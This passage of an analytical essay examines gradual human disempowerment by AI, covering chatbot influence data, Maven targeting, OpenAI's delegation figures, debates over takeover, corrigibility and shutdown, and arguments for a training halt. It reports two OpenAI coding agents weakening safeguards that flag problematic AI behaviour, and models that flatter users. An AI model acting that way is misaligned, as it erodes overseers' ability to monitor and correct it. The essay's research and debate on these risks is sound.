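These ratings measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely reveals whether the user's beliefs or actions changed. The researchers also found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, for example when a user ended a relationship or confronted someone because of a false belief. They found signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%, usually when a user returned to express regret about a message the model had drafted. They found no clear case of actual value judgment distortion.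 The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following a model's advice never tell the model.

The trend over time comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, and rose sharply around June 2025. A shift towards riskier subjects does not fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those subjects. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and who rates conversations or which ones they rate may have changed. For instance, as models make fewer basic errors, users may have less reason to complain about them, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

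Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than average. Ratings were less positive when users had acted on the model's advice and regretted it, but conversations with signs that reality distortion had actually occurred still scored above average. People may therefore fail to notice when a model has misled them, and companies that train models on user ratings could reinforce the problem. The researchers tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

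This study comes closer than most to measuring influence, but it covers only people's influence over their own beliefs and choices. Someone could let Claude write every message to a partner and still vote, strike and sue as effectively as before. People would lose collective influence if many of them adopted the same opinions from a few models, because elections and markets would then reflect the models' output. The study did not track users across conversations, so it could not test for this.

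In 2026 Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital surveyed nearly 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though lonely people may also be more likely to seek an AI friend. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so for most of them AI has not replaced human company.

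Adults form such ties too. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) estimated that 27% of American internet users have significant emotional or social ties to AI.

These figures measure use, and people don't always follow the advice they ask for. A British poll by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, comes a little closer to measuring influence. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026) reports that more than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. This suggests that some people trust AI more than those close to them, at least on some questions. But the people who chose to ask AI may have been less satisfied with the advice they were getting elsewhere.

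### Military targeting with Maven

Maven, a US military system built by the technology company Palantir, uses AI to combine intelligence and identify possible targets. It helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

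The cause of that strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. According to a September report in Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said a human makes the final decision. Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

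A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. This average does not show how long anyone spent judging each target, because many teams could have worked at once and officers could have reviewed some targets weeks earlier. The figure measures how much the military used AI, and possibly how much it delegated.

To judge whether officers kept their influence, investigators would need to know how often officers rejected Maven's suggestions and whether they had the time and independent information to do so. If officers approved nearly everything, including targets that other evidence should have ruled out, the human decision was largely a formality. That would show a loss of judgment within the military, but not necessarily a loss of civilian influence over it, which depends partly on whether elected representatives can obtain the findings and change how the armed forces use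 the system.

### Research at OpenAI

AI companies probably delegate more of their own work to AI than most organisations do, and OpenAI has published some of the clearest figures. In *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, it estimated how often its coding agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

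| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase does not purely reflect better models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, though a switch to more expensive models may explain some of the rise.

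Two months earlier, OpenAI had said that its agents produced more than three days of research output for every day of human work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). That figure measures the volume of work. The completion rates are better evidence of delegation because they count tasks that agents finished on their own, but they do not measure who controls the research. A scientist who assigns forty tasks to agents and chooses which results to pursue may have more influence over the project than before.

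OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but the answer matters because implicit alignment relies on organisations needing people. The researchers' answers suggest that they need the agents more than they need some of their colleagues, though they would still need most of them.

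In October OpenAI reported an incident that comes closer to a loss of control, in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. This reduced people's ability to oversee the agents, at least for a time. But OpenAI found the problem, so its staff could still correct it. Gradual disempowerment would be further along if they had noticed the problem but been unable to work without the agents that caused it.

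### What would count as a loss of control

These figures show people delegating work to AI, most clearly at OpenAI, where delegation rose quickly during 2026. Organisations elsewhere may still be far from delegating everything that existing models could do. None of this evidence shows a loss of collective human control. Such a loss would mean that voters, workers or officials had acted together to change what a societal system was doing, and had failed because AI had made the system less dependent on them.

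The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because few researchers have looked for this kind of loss, and because in the milder of the two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay well off as they lose influence. The second reason also makes the theory difficult to test. If prosperity, stable employment and regular elections are compatible with gradual disempowerment, its proponents need to say in advance what they would expect to see if it were not happening.

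One useful test of how much influence people still have is to plant errors in an AI's recommendations. A bank could give its loan officers 100 applications in which the model's recommendation was clearly wrong, mixed in with ordinary ones. If the officers caught 90, they would still be making the decisions, but if they caught only five, the bank would have delegated its lending to the model, whatever its official policy. Courts, hospitals and armed forces could run similar tests in exercises, and publish how often people overruled AI and whether they were right to.

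Another test is for an organisation to run a process without AI for a month and record the cost, the delay and whether enough trained people remain to do the work. A temporary drop in output would show that the organisation depended on AI. If it could not do the work at all, or could not stop using AI without falling behind competitors that kept using it, its managers would have lost a choice they once had. Repeating the test every year would show whether reversal was becoming harder, which would help in judging how close the point of no return is.

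Measuring collective influence requires data on what happens when people push for change. Researchers could compare strikes in industries that adopted AI early with strikes in similar industries that adopted it late, to see whether workers' success rates diverged. For public agencies, they could measure how closely decisions followed changes in voters' preferences, or how often citizens won appeals, before and after each agency delegated work to AI. The timing of adoption would help separate AI's effect from other political changes, though agencies that adopt early may differ in other ways.

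To measure AI's influence on culture, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different AI models, or to none, and follow them for months. If people's political and moral views moved towards those in their assigned model's answers and stayed there, that would be evidence of influence, which hours of use are not. A government could also use measures like these to decide when a halt might end, but it would need to start collecting the data soon, while some organisations have still delegated little to AI and can serve as a comparison.

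## Is the danger real, and is it separate from AI takeover and human power grabs?

Even good evidence that most people were losing influence would not show who was gaining it. A few executives and officials might be, which would be power concentration. Or AI systems might be gaining it while pursuing goals that nobody intended, which is the older problem of misaligned AI. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* describes two other possible outcomes. In one, everyone is stuck in a situation that nobody wanted, like countries in an arms race. In the other, human ideas and values stop shaping the future. Gradual disempowerment is a separate danger only if it could lead to one of these two outcomes even when AI does what its owners intend.

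### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought who has studied AI-enabled coups, does not consider gradual disempowerment an important risk in itself. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the most convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration, though he finds the idea useful for thinking about those two risks. He concedes that everyone could lose power even with aligned AI, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

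He first argues that if wages disappeared, people would still have income from capital, because they own it and could have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they ran on. The systems would then have little to save, and governments could tax whatever was left. People would also keep their influence over culture, because even if AI made the songs and films, people would still choose which ones to pay for.

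Davidson finds it hardest to see how the people at the top would lose power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people control the most important decisions. Aligned AI would truthfully warn them if they were about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. Ordinary citizens could lose their influence over the state, but he thinks it would pass to these people.

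He also thinks a slow process leaves time to respond. A coup or an AI takeover might be over before anyone could resist it, whereas people could study gradual disempowerment as it happened, with help from better AI than exists today. This is an argument against halting now even if the danger is real.

Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about twenty frontier companies and hundreds of smaller ones selling AI that does not seek power but only partly serves its users. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers, and they adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Eventually, anyone who wants to stay competitive has to use AI that diverts more than 99% of the value it creates to its own ends.

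He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. It requires AI to remain moderately misaligned for years, and he suspects it would not. Millions of mostly aligned AI researchers could probably finish solving the alignment problem. If they were secretly sabotaging the work instead, the danger would again be AI takeover.

### What "aligned" means

Jan Kulveit, the 2025 paper's first author, replied beneath Davidson's post that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. In a modest sense, an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with such AI, even without power concentration. In a much more ambitious sense, an aligned AI does what humanity as a whole would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.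 He accepts that this kind of AI would prevent the problem.

The distinction only partly resolves the disagreement. Davidson replied that even if AI were aligned only in the modest sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than he now does about power-seeking AI.

Much of the remaining dispute is about whom the AI would serve. Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. If a government's AI served the president personally, the country would be on its way to a dictatorship, and he expects officials and citizens to fight that. If it served the state itself, officials would approve decisions they no longer really made. He compares them to the British monarch, in whose name the government still does many things.

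Another participant in the discussion objected that kings lost their power through something more like a takeover, or the threat of one, than a slow drift. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British monarchs gave up powers with those examples in mind. Davidson asked why heads of government would not see the change coming and adjust the AI's goals.

A bank's lending model illustrates Kulveit's point. Suppose the model maximises the bank's profits. The chief executive could order it to lend more leniently to a struggling town, but shareholders might then replace the chief executive. The model does what it is told, yet nobody at the bank has much freedom to lend differently. Banks already face this pressure, but AI removes the loan officers who might quietly resist it.

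### Whether index funds and taxes would protect people

Davidson's case depends heavily on people continuing to benefit from what they own. An index fund, which holds a small piece of every company on a list, seems a simple way to share in an AI boom without understanding it. Kulveit replied that an economy is difficult to index during radical technological change, and cited AI researcher Beren Millidge's post *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*.

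Another co-author gave the example that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, however good the advice they received. Davidson's side pointed out that such restrictions would bind AI systems at least as much as people. They would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, which is the outcome Davidson expects.

Property and taxes also depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson asked why this dependence would matter more than it does today. The co-author answered that a worker who loses all their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. If everyone lived on investments or government payments, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

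Kulveit added that people do not necessarily control money collected in their name. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a real say over the customs duties its medieval predecessors collected, and could spend the money, but the present king has no such say and cannot spend what it collects.

Kulveit also rejected the idea that consumers would keep culture aligned with their interests, arguing that culture largely determines what consumers want. He said that anonymous political accounts run from India and Pakistan, often by people with almost no economic power, influence even Elon Musk's views. Davidson replied that people would still control this influence because they would own the AI that produced culture.

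These replies make it plausible that ordinary shareholders and taxpayers could lose a great deal, but they are less convincing that the few dozen people at the top would too. One co-author suggested that a leader might agree to let AI take over after a century in return for wealth and power until then, and that rivals would have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Leaders who wanted to cooperate might also fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Both are possible, but neither is the concrete story Davidson asked for, in which well-informed people with honest AI advisers all lose anyway.

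If Davidson is right, the case for a halt has to rest on misalignment or power concentration. Barnett and Scher already base their case largely on such dangers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) powerful enough to dominate humanity would give whoever controlled it an unparalleled concentration of power. Plausibly, no human can be trusted with that much power. A training halt could keep anyone from building such a system.

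The change of grounds still matters because it changes the halt's purpose. A halt meant to prevent misalignment would no longer be needed once developers could reliably align AI. But reliable alignment wouldn't prevent power concentration, and could make that danger worse.

Both of these dangers may also become more severe if people lose their economic importance. Another participant in the discussion observed that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic while the economy still needed people. A co-author agreed, noting that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a similar interaction, in which dependence on AI weakens a society's protection against catastrophe, and a catastrophe speeds up disempowerment. Advocates of a halt can reasonably argue that disempowerment makes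 misalignment worse, but they should not then count the same effect as a separate reason to halt.

### Whether society would stop the process by itself

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a different criticism. He accepts that AI could disrupt many parts of society, but doubts that technical progress would continue undisturbed while it did. He argues that all the feedback in the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues makes matters worse, but societies also produce feedback that slows a process down, because people who are losing out organise, vote and strike.

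Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, who destroyed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which farm workers broke threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. But people whose jobs and investments depend on AI could form a bloc to defend it.

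He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control the use of AI and public discussion of it. A single global and permanent outcome therefore seems less likely to him than to Kulveit and colleagues.

The paper's title refers to a point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. A rumour that a sound bank is failing can make it fail, because depositors withdraw their money. Fear of AI could do the opposite and prevent what people fear.

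This is a good criticism of any account in which the public doesn't resist. But it relies on historical analogy, with no estimate of how likely effective resistance is, and its examples are mixed, since the Luddites and the Swing rioters had little lasting effect on the use of machines. Jedlička acknowledges that governments could suppress unrest and entrench the existing order, and that disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt. Workers have also drawn much of their power from being needed, so resistance would probably work best early, before AI had replaced many of them.

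If unrest, or a collapse in demand as wages fell, cut spending on new models, part of the aim of a training halt would be achieved without a law, and the halt would add less. But nobody could rely on such a slowdown. It might come after the point of no return, or affect one country but not its rivals. It might even speed up the replacement of people for a while, if companies short of money cut costs by using existing models more.

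A halt demanded by voters would be an example of the reaction Jedlička describes, so his argument makes the danger less certain without removing the case for a halt. It gives reason to doubt forecasts in which nothing interrupts the process, and perhaps to think a halt is more politically achievable than those forecasts imply.

### AI that people can switch off

Some AI safety researchers try to build corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down. Supporters argue that it would also solve gradual disempowerment, because a corrigible AI would act as an extension of its user, like a prosthetic leg, and so add to that person's power. Anyone who disliked where things were heading could change their AI's instructions.

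AI affects people other than its user. If a bank's lending model rejects a shopkeeper's application, the shopkeeper cannot shut it down, even if the bank's chief executive can do so at any moment. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), which proposes making AI want to shut itself down, acknowledges that even if the technique worked as well as its designers hope, it would not settle how AI affects society, or how that depends on who controls it.

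People who have the power to shut down an AI system may still be unable to use it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a stage at which removing AI from essential infrastructure and markets would risk their collapse. A government could keep the legal right and the technical means to shut down the AI running its electricity grid, but not dare to use them. Competition could have a similar effect much earlier, since a bank that switched off its model might lose its customers to a rival that kept its model running.

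Competition could also discourage companies from using corrigible AI. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the techniques researchers have proposed for making AI accept shutdown greatly reduce its performance. If so, most companies might not adopt a solution even if one existed.

Supporters can answer that capable, obedient AI would help people escape such traps. It could warn rival banks or governments where their competition was leading and help them negotiate a way out. But the same AI could help each side devise better threats. Leaders often choose advisers who tell them what they want to hear, and they could choose their AI the same way. The disagreement is largely about whether cooperation becomes easier or harder when everyone grows more capable at once. There is little evidence yet about AI that capable.

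The claim that people could be *permanently* disempowered by AI they can shut down needs further argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that an existential argument must explain how people's options become permanently unavailable. Shutting AI down remains an option even if it would be very disruptive. If shutting down the grid's AI overnight would cause a disaster, a government could train engineers for twenty years and phase it out. To show that the loss was permanent, Kulveit and colleagues would have to explain what would prevent such a slow withdrawal every time people attempted it. Competition between states might prevent it, or the population might no longer want to withdraw.

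Humanity could also keep control of its future without directly controlling AI systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out how people might do this by keeping control of the things they care about. For example, they might be unable to steer a superhuman medical AI but still be able to decide how their hospitals treat them.

So corrigibility is probably not enough, and gradual disempowerment does look like a separate danger here, because every AI system in this scenario obeys its operator. But if people cannot switch AI off because they depend on it too much, the immediate cause of the danger is that dependence. That supports keeping people able to do the work themselves at least as strongly as it supports ending training.

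### Whether peaceful disempowerment would be bad

All of these arguments assume that people should want to keep their influence, which Matthew Barnett disputes. He is a cofounder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and is not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher. In a January 2025 comment on the forum post where Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper, he argued that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good.

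Like Duvenaud, Barnett compares people to the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, but he draws the opposite lesson. Aristocrats lost relative power, but many did not become worse off, and almost everyone else gained. In the same way, legally protected people could own property and trade with AI systems with their own goals. The AI systems might also be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Barnett compares them to children, whom people allow to grow up and pursue their own aims. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls the preference for human values over AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial moral perspective.

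Barnett had drawn a related distinction in April 2024, in a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. In one possible outcome, humans would receive less than 1% of the world's income but still live very well. Barnett thought this was acceptable and more or less what to expect by default. He thought a much worse outcome, such as permanent oppression, was less likely, and complained that the word "disempowerment" covered both. Dung replied that he mainly meant the worse outcome, but that both would be significant.

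Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* asks what it means for humanity to be disempowered, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises three mechanisms from it: domination, in which AI exercises power over people; incapacitation, in which AI undermines their ability to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which AI plays the main part in determining humanity's future. The outcome Barnett considers good involves disenfranchisement without the other two. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports Bales's view that many such kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

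Ian Turner, replying to Barnett, asked what people could offer in trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people could live on income from land, businesses and investments, as retired people do. He said the law would protect them, just as it protects any individual today from the far greater combined power of everyone else. Turner objected that chimpanzees could not have established a law that kept humans out of their habitat. He added that if AI systems earned higher returns on capital than people did, they would eventually own nearly all of it.

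A simple example shows how both could be partly right. Suppose people start with 99% of all capital and earn 5% a year, AI systems start with 1% and earn 8%, and both reinvest everything. The AI systems would overtake people after about 163 years, by which time people's own wealth would have grown about 2,800-fold. People would have become enormously rich but lost most of their influence over the economy. Turner's worry becomes serious if AI systems can then outbid people for scarce things such as land, or stop respecting people's property.

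Barnett's comparison with the law today is the weakest part of his argument. The law protects a weak individual because many other people have an interest in upholding it and the power to do so. If people as a group lost that power, their safety would depend on the goodwill of AI systems, or of whoever controlled them. That goodwill might last, but people would have no remedy if it didn't.

His moral argument also depends on whether AI systems have experiences and interests. If they do, a future that they shape could be valuable, but otherwise much of the world's activity might benefit nobody. Davidson offers a different reason to deliberately hand AI lasting authority: aligned AI could be wiser and less selfish than human leaders, so refusing could be a grave mistake. This reason applies even if AI has no experiences, but people would need to know that the AI is aligned.

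Unlike the other objections, Barnett's would entirely remove this reason for a halt if it succeeded, because an acceptable outcome does not need to be prevented. It would not affect arguments based on violent takeover or oppression, which he also considers bad. It is much weaker as a reason to hurry, because someone who finds his future attractive could still want to know whether AI systems have interests, and whether legal protections would last, before taking a step that people could not reverse.

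## What is the argument for a halt, and who makes it?

Someone can accept that gradual disempowerment is real, and that it would be bad, without concluding that anybody should stop training AI models. Advocates of a halt rarely set out all the steps in between, but together their arguments amount to six premises:

1. As AI becomes more capable, societal systems need people less.
2. Competition forces organisations to replace people with AI, even when they would rather not.
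3. Past some point, people can no longer regain the influence they have lost.
4. Aligning individual AI systems does not prevent this, and nobody has a plan that would.
5. A halt would prevent the loss, or usefully delay it, at an acceptable cost.
6. No milder measure would do as well.

If all six are true, governments should halt frontier AI development.

Kulveit and colleagues argued for premises 1 to 4 in a 2025 paper, but not for premises 5 and 6. To mitigate disempowerment, they propose measuring it, taxing AI revenue and redistributing the money, requiring human oversight of key decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and encouraging cultural norms that favour human agency. They also suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that would represent people's interests, and better forecasting. None of these measures would stop a developer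 from training a more capable model.

Some invented figures show how much the conclusion depends on premises 5 and 6. Suppose the chance of permanent disempowerment is 20% if nobody intervenes, 14% with the best available limits on delegation, and 10% with a halt. Premises 1 to 4 help to estimate only the first figure. The halt lowers the chance by ten percentage points, but that is only four more than the limits do, and those four points have to outweigh the halt's additional drawbacks. If existing models would keep replacing people even after a halt, the chance with a halt might be 19%, and the limits would be the better policy.

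The paper's remark that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan is weak support for a halt by elimination, because it could equally express doubt about a halt. Proposals to pause AI were well known by January 2025, and if the authors had considered one of them a plausible plan, they would presumably have said so.

### The case that a halt would help

*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues directly for premise 5. It discusses dangers that would remain even if developers learned to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They include gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment, AI-enabled coups and the mistreatment of AI systems that may have interests of their own. Research usually addresses one of these problems at a time, but a global moratorium on superintelligence would give people longer to work on all of them.

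The essay's author thinks that failing to solve even one of these problems could be catastrophic. If there were five problems, and researchers had an independent 70% chance of solving each in time, they would have a 17% chance of solving all five.

The essay rejects the hope that an aligned superintelligence could solve the problems itself. If its values are fixed, people must settle difficult moral questions before they build it. If its operators can change its values, whoever gets access first could use it to seize power. As a compromise, one reader suggested an AI that would refuse to help with power grabs but would let its values change through a legitimate process with many parties' approval. The author doubted that anyone knows how to build such a system. The reader still favoured pausing or slowing down.

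The author writes, however, that if AI-enabled totalitarianism were the only problem left, working on it directly might be better than campaigning for a pause. The same reasoning presumably applies to gradual disempowerment, which would make it a weaker ground for a halt on its own.

A companion essay, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, also argues for a pause on the grounds that AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment but mostly ignore the other problems, so waiting for them to solve those is less likely to work. It also warns that people might waste the extra time, because most of them care little about questions such as the welfare of AI systems. This is probably less of a risk for gradual disempowerment, since people do care about their jobs and votes. The author is unsure whether a pause is achievable or would help, but has stronger doubts about the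 alternatives.

The companion essay also considers pausing later. Developers would first build roughly human-level AI, use it to help with the remaining problems, and stop before superintelligence. This order might make sense for moral questions that need more thought, but it suits gradual disempowerment badly, because human-level AI is what companies would use to replace people.

### The case against milder measures

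Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, supports premise 6 in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, his response to the 2025 paper. He asks how a world that cannot agree to stop developing more capable AI could agree to stop using it, when almost every organisation has a reason to use it.

He expects the paper's proposals to hold up poorly under this pressure. If the law barred AI systems from owning assets, they could find people to hold the assets for them. If it required human oversight, the overseers would know that the AI made better decisions than they did, and that their employers might replace them if they slowed it down. If a bank were forced to keep its loan officers, they could end up approving whatever the model suggested.

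David Krueger, the co-author of the 2025 paper who has written about delegation to untrustworthy AI, raised a problem of enforcement in two interviews in 2026. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, Mattila asked him whether governments could instead prohibit AI from controlling money or making certain decisions. Krueger answered that enforcing such a rule would take unprecedented surveillance, because people can run AI software on their own computers. Unless governments prevent dangerous systems from existing or spreading, he expects openly available versions to follow within roughly a year. Governments would then have to monitor what everyone did with every computer, which could itself lead to a dangerous concentration of power.

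These are serious objections to a rule against all delegation, but they are weaker against rules for large organisations. For example, a bank regulator can ask who approved a loan without monitoring people's home computers.

Krueger's objection also counts against a training halt, because a halt would leave existing models on the same computers, available to make the same decisions. His argument supports his own proposal, which is to remove advanced AI together with the hardware it needs.

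### Krueger's call to stop now

Krueger helped set up the UK government's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024, partly because he thought its work was inadequate given the risk. He now runs Evitable, which campaigns for enforceable international limits on AI capabilities. He told Mattila that the simplest approach would probably be to get rid of giant AI data centres, recent AI chips and the advanced techniques for manufacturing them. People would keep their consumer electronics and use the time to work out the technical and social questions properly. This would combine a comprehensive halt with an end to advanced chip production.

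Krueger wants governments to act immediately, partly because nobody knows where the point of no return is. Stopping would also take time, since the United States would have to decide to stop, reach an agreement with China and then bring in other countries. Stopping is also getting harder as AI companies grow richer, more data centres open and society comes to depend more on AI. He compares the situation to a train heading for a cliff while its brakes wear out.

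Some researchers would rather continue development until more advanced models can help with safety research, and pause then. Krueger objects that this plan requires people to know at what point development becomes too dangerous, stop before they reach it, and make sure they are still able to stop.

The point about dependence comes directly from the theory of gradual disempowerment, but it supports an early comprehensive halt more strongly than an early training halt. A bank that has dismissed its loan officers would strongly oppose a halt that took away its lending model. It would have less reason to oppose a training halt, which would deprive it only of future improvements. Dependence could still make a training halt harder to achieve indirectly, because the bank's fees help pay for the developer's lobbying as well as its next model.

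Krueger's main concern is extinction, which he considers more likely than not on the current path. In a January 2026 essay published by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, he says it could happen quickly, through rogue AI, or more gradually, through disempowerment. He calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI because he thinks other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

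Krueger told Mattila that disempowerment would be very bad even if people survived. They might live on the margins of a society run by AI, which could treat them as people now treat pets or farm animals. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a large part of his case for a halt, but it is not his only argument.

Mattila, who is sceptical of both doomsday scenarios and government intervention, objected that enforcing the ban would give governments extraordinary power over information and private business. He also doubted that AI could take over everywhere, because people are good at resisting new technology even when it would help them. Krueger agreed that many people would not adopt AI, but thought they would become weaker and easier to exploit. He thought the most aggressive adopters would make the most money, but only by letting AI decide how to spend it.

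Other advocates rely less on gradual disempowerment. A shorter version of Barnett and Scher's argument, posted on an AI safety forum, adds it to the four dangers in their research agenda and treats each of the five as reasonable grounds for a pause on its own. But the post describes gradual disempowerment in only a few lines and does not explain why a pause would work better against it than limits on delegation.

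### Two proposals to stop before superintelligence

In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes stopping AI development short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He would cap the computing power used to train a model and the computing power used to run one. He would also impose strict liability on AGI developers and set tiered safety and security standards.

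Unlike a training halt, a cap on running models could restrict some that already exist. How much it slowed the replacement of people would depend on whether it applied to each copy of a model or to all the copies together. A bank could get around a per-copy cap by running more copies, each below the cap, whereas a cap on the total could limit how many loan officers the model replaced.

Aguirre's stated reason is that people could "lose control of our future", which covers both gradual disempowerment and sudden takeovers. He wants developers to build AI that remains a tool. This would not necessarily protect the loan officers, because a lending model can replace them and still be a tool.

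Mowshowitz comes closer to making the loss of human control his main reason for a halt. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses plans in which AI systems eventually take charge. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as doomed, except not building superintelligence. He thinks most leaders of AI companies know that people do not want AI in charge, but lack a better plan and hope that something democratic will emerge.

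He had been less hopeful about stopping in his response to the 2025 paper, where he wrote that refusing to build superintelligence did not seem to be "on the table". As a fallback, he suggested that developers could first solve alignment and then ask the aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment. He warned that this could fail if people had already taken irreversible steps, such as making superintelligence generally available. He also described gradual disempowerment as the danger humanity would face in the *good* scenario, after surviving misalignment and misuse.

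The point of no return could come long before any visible catastrophe. Mowshowitz quoted the AI safety researcher Davidad, who thought in early 2025 that extinction was 10 to 20 years away but that an irrecoverable loss of control might be only one to five years away. Mowshowitz found this plausible, and thought the point of no return might already have passed with the release of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just made available for anyone to download.

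An earlier point of no return strengthens the case for a halt only if that point is still ahead. A halt is urgent if the point is a few years away, but if it passed when a downloadable model appeared, stopping the next training run would not restore people's influence.

A ban on superintelligence would also be less strict than a halt at today's frontier, because developers could keep improving models up to the level of superintelligence. If AI only has to match people to replace them, most of gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone breaking the ban.

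### What the paper's other authors want

David Duvenaud, another co-author, is at least as pessimistic as Krueger but has different priorities. In his August 2025 interview with Wiblin, he put the probability of "doom" by 2100, by which he meant the destruction of almost everything he values, at 70% to 80%. He thought the most likely course was some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or a much faster takeover. Much of his pessimism comes from his view that competition tends to replace people with something more competitive that cares only about growth.

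The published highlights of the interview contain no call for a halt. Duvenaud wants people to improve their institutions, forecasting and ways of coordinating before they lose the power to do so. He said that Deger Turan, a co-author who heads the forecasting platform Metaculus, was helping to create an index of gradual disempowerment.

Duvenaud was working on a related project, training language models only on text written before a date such as 1930. Researchers could ask such a model to predict the headlines of 1940 and check how well it did. Once they had a method that worked on the past, they could apply it to a current model to forecast the 2030s. If the forecasts were accurate, governments might foresee a loss of influence in time to prevent it.

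He also gave a reason to doubt that elections alone would produce effective limits. He expects politicians to promise human oversight and protection from automation, then find that competition prevents them from delivering either. Voters would be frustrated each time, but could not vote for a policy that no government was able to carry out. This objection to national limits on delegation would also apply to a national halt.

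Jan Kulveit and Davidson discussed in 2025 whether gradual disempowerment is a separate danger, but they did not settle what to do about it. The paper's omission of a halt is not evidence that a halt would fail, since an author can leave one out because it looks unachievable or because the research is at an early stage. But advocates cannot cite the paper as support for a halt.

### The dispute over handover

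In autumn 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue openly about handover, which means deliberately giving AI systems lasting authority over humanity's direction. Gradual disempowerment could lead to much the same result without anyone choosing it.

In *Handing over humanity* (11 November 2026), Teslo described a conversation with an employee of a large AI company. The employee expected humanity to be permanently disempowered under an AI that he hoped would be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he saw no other option once it existed.

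Others argue that handing control to AI is desirable. Teslo quotes an essay by Scott Alexander, a prominent writer on AI, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would have consented. Her main objection, even to futures in which everyone lives comfortably, is the loss of self-determination. She says she wants to bring more people into the debate, in San Francisco and beyond.

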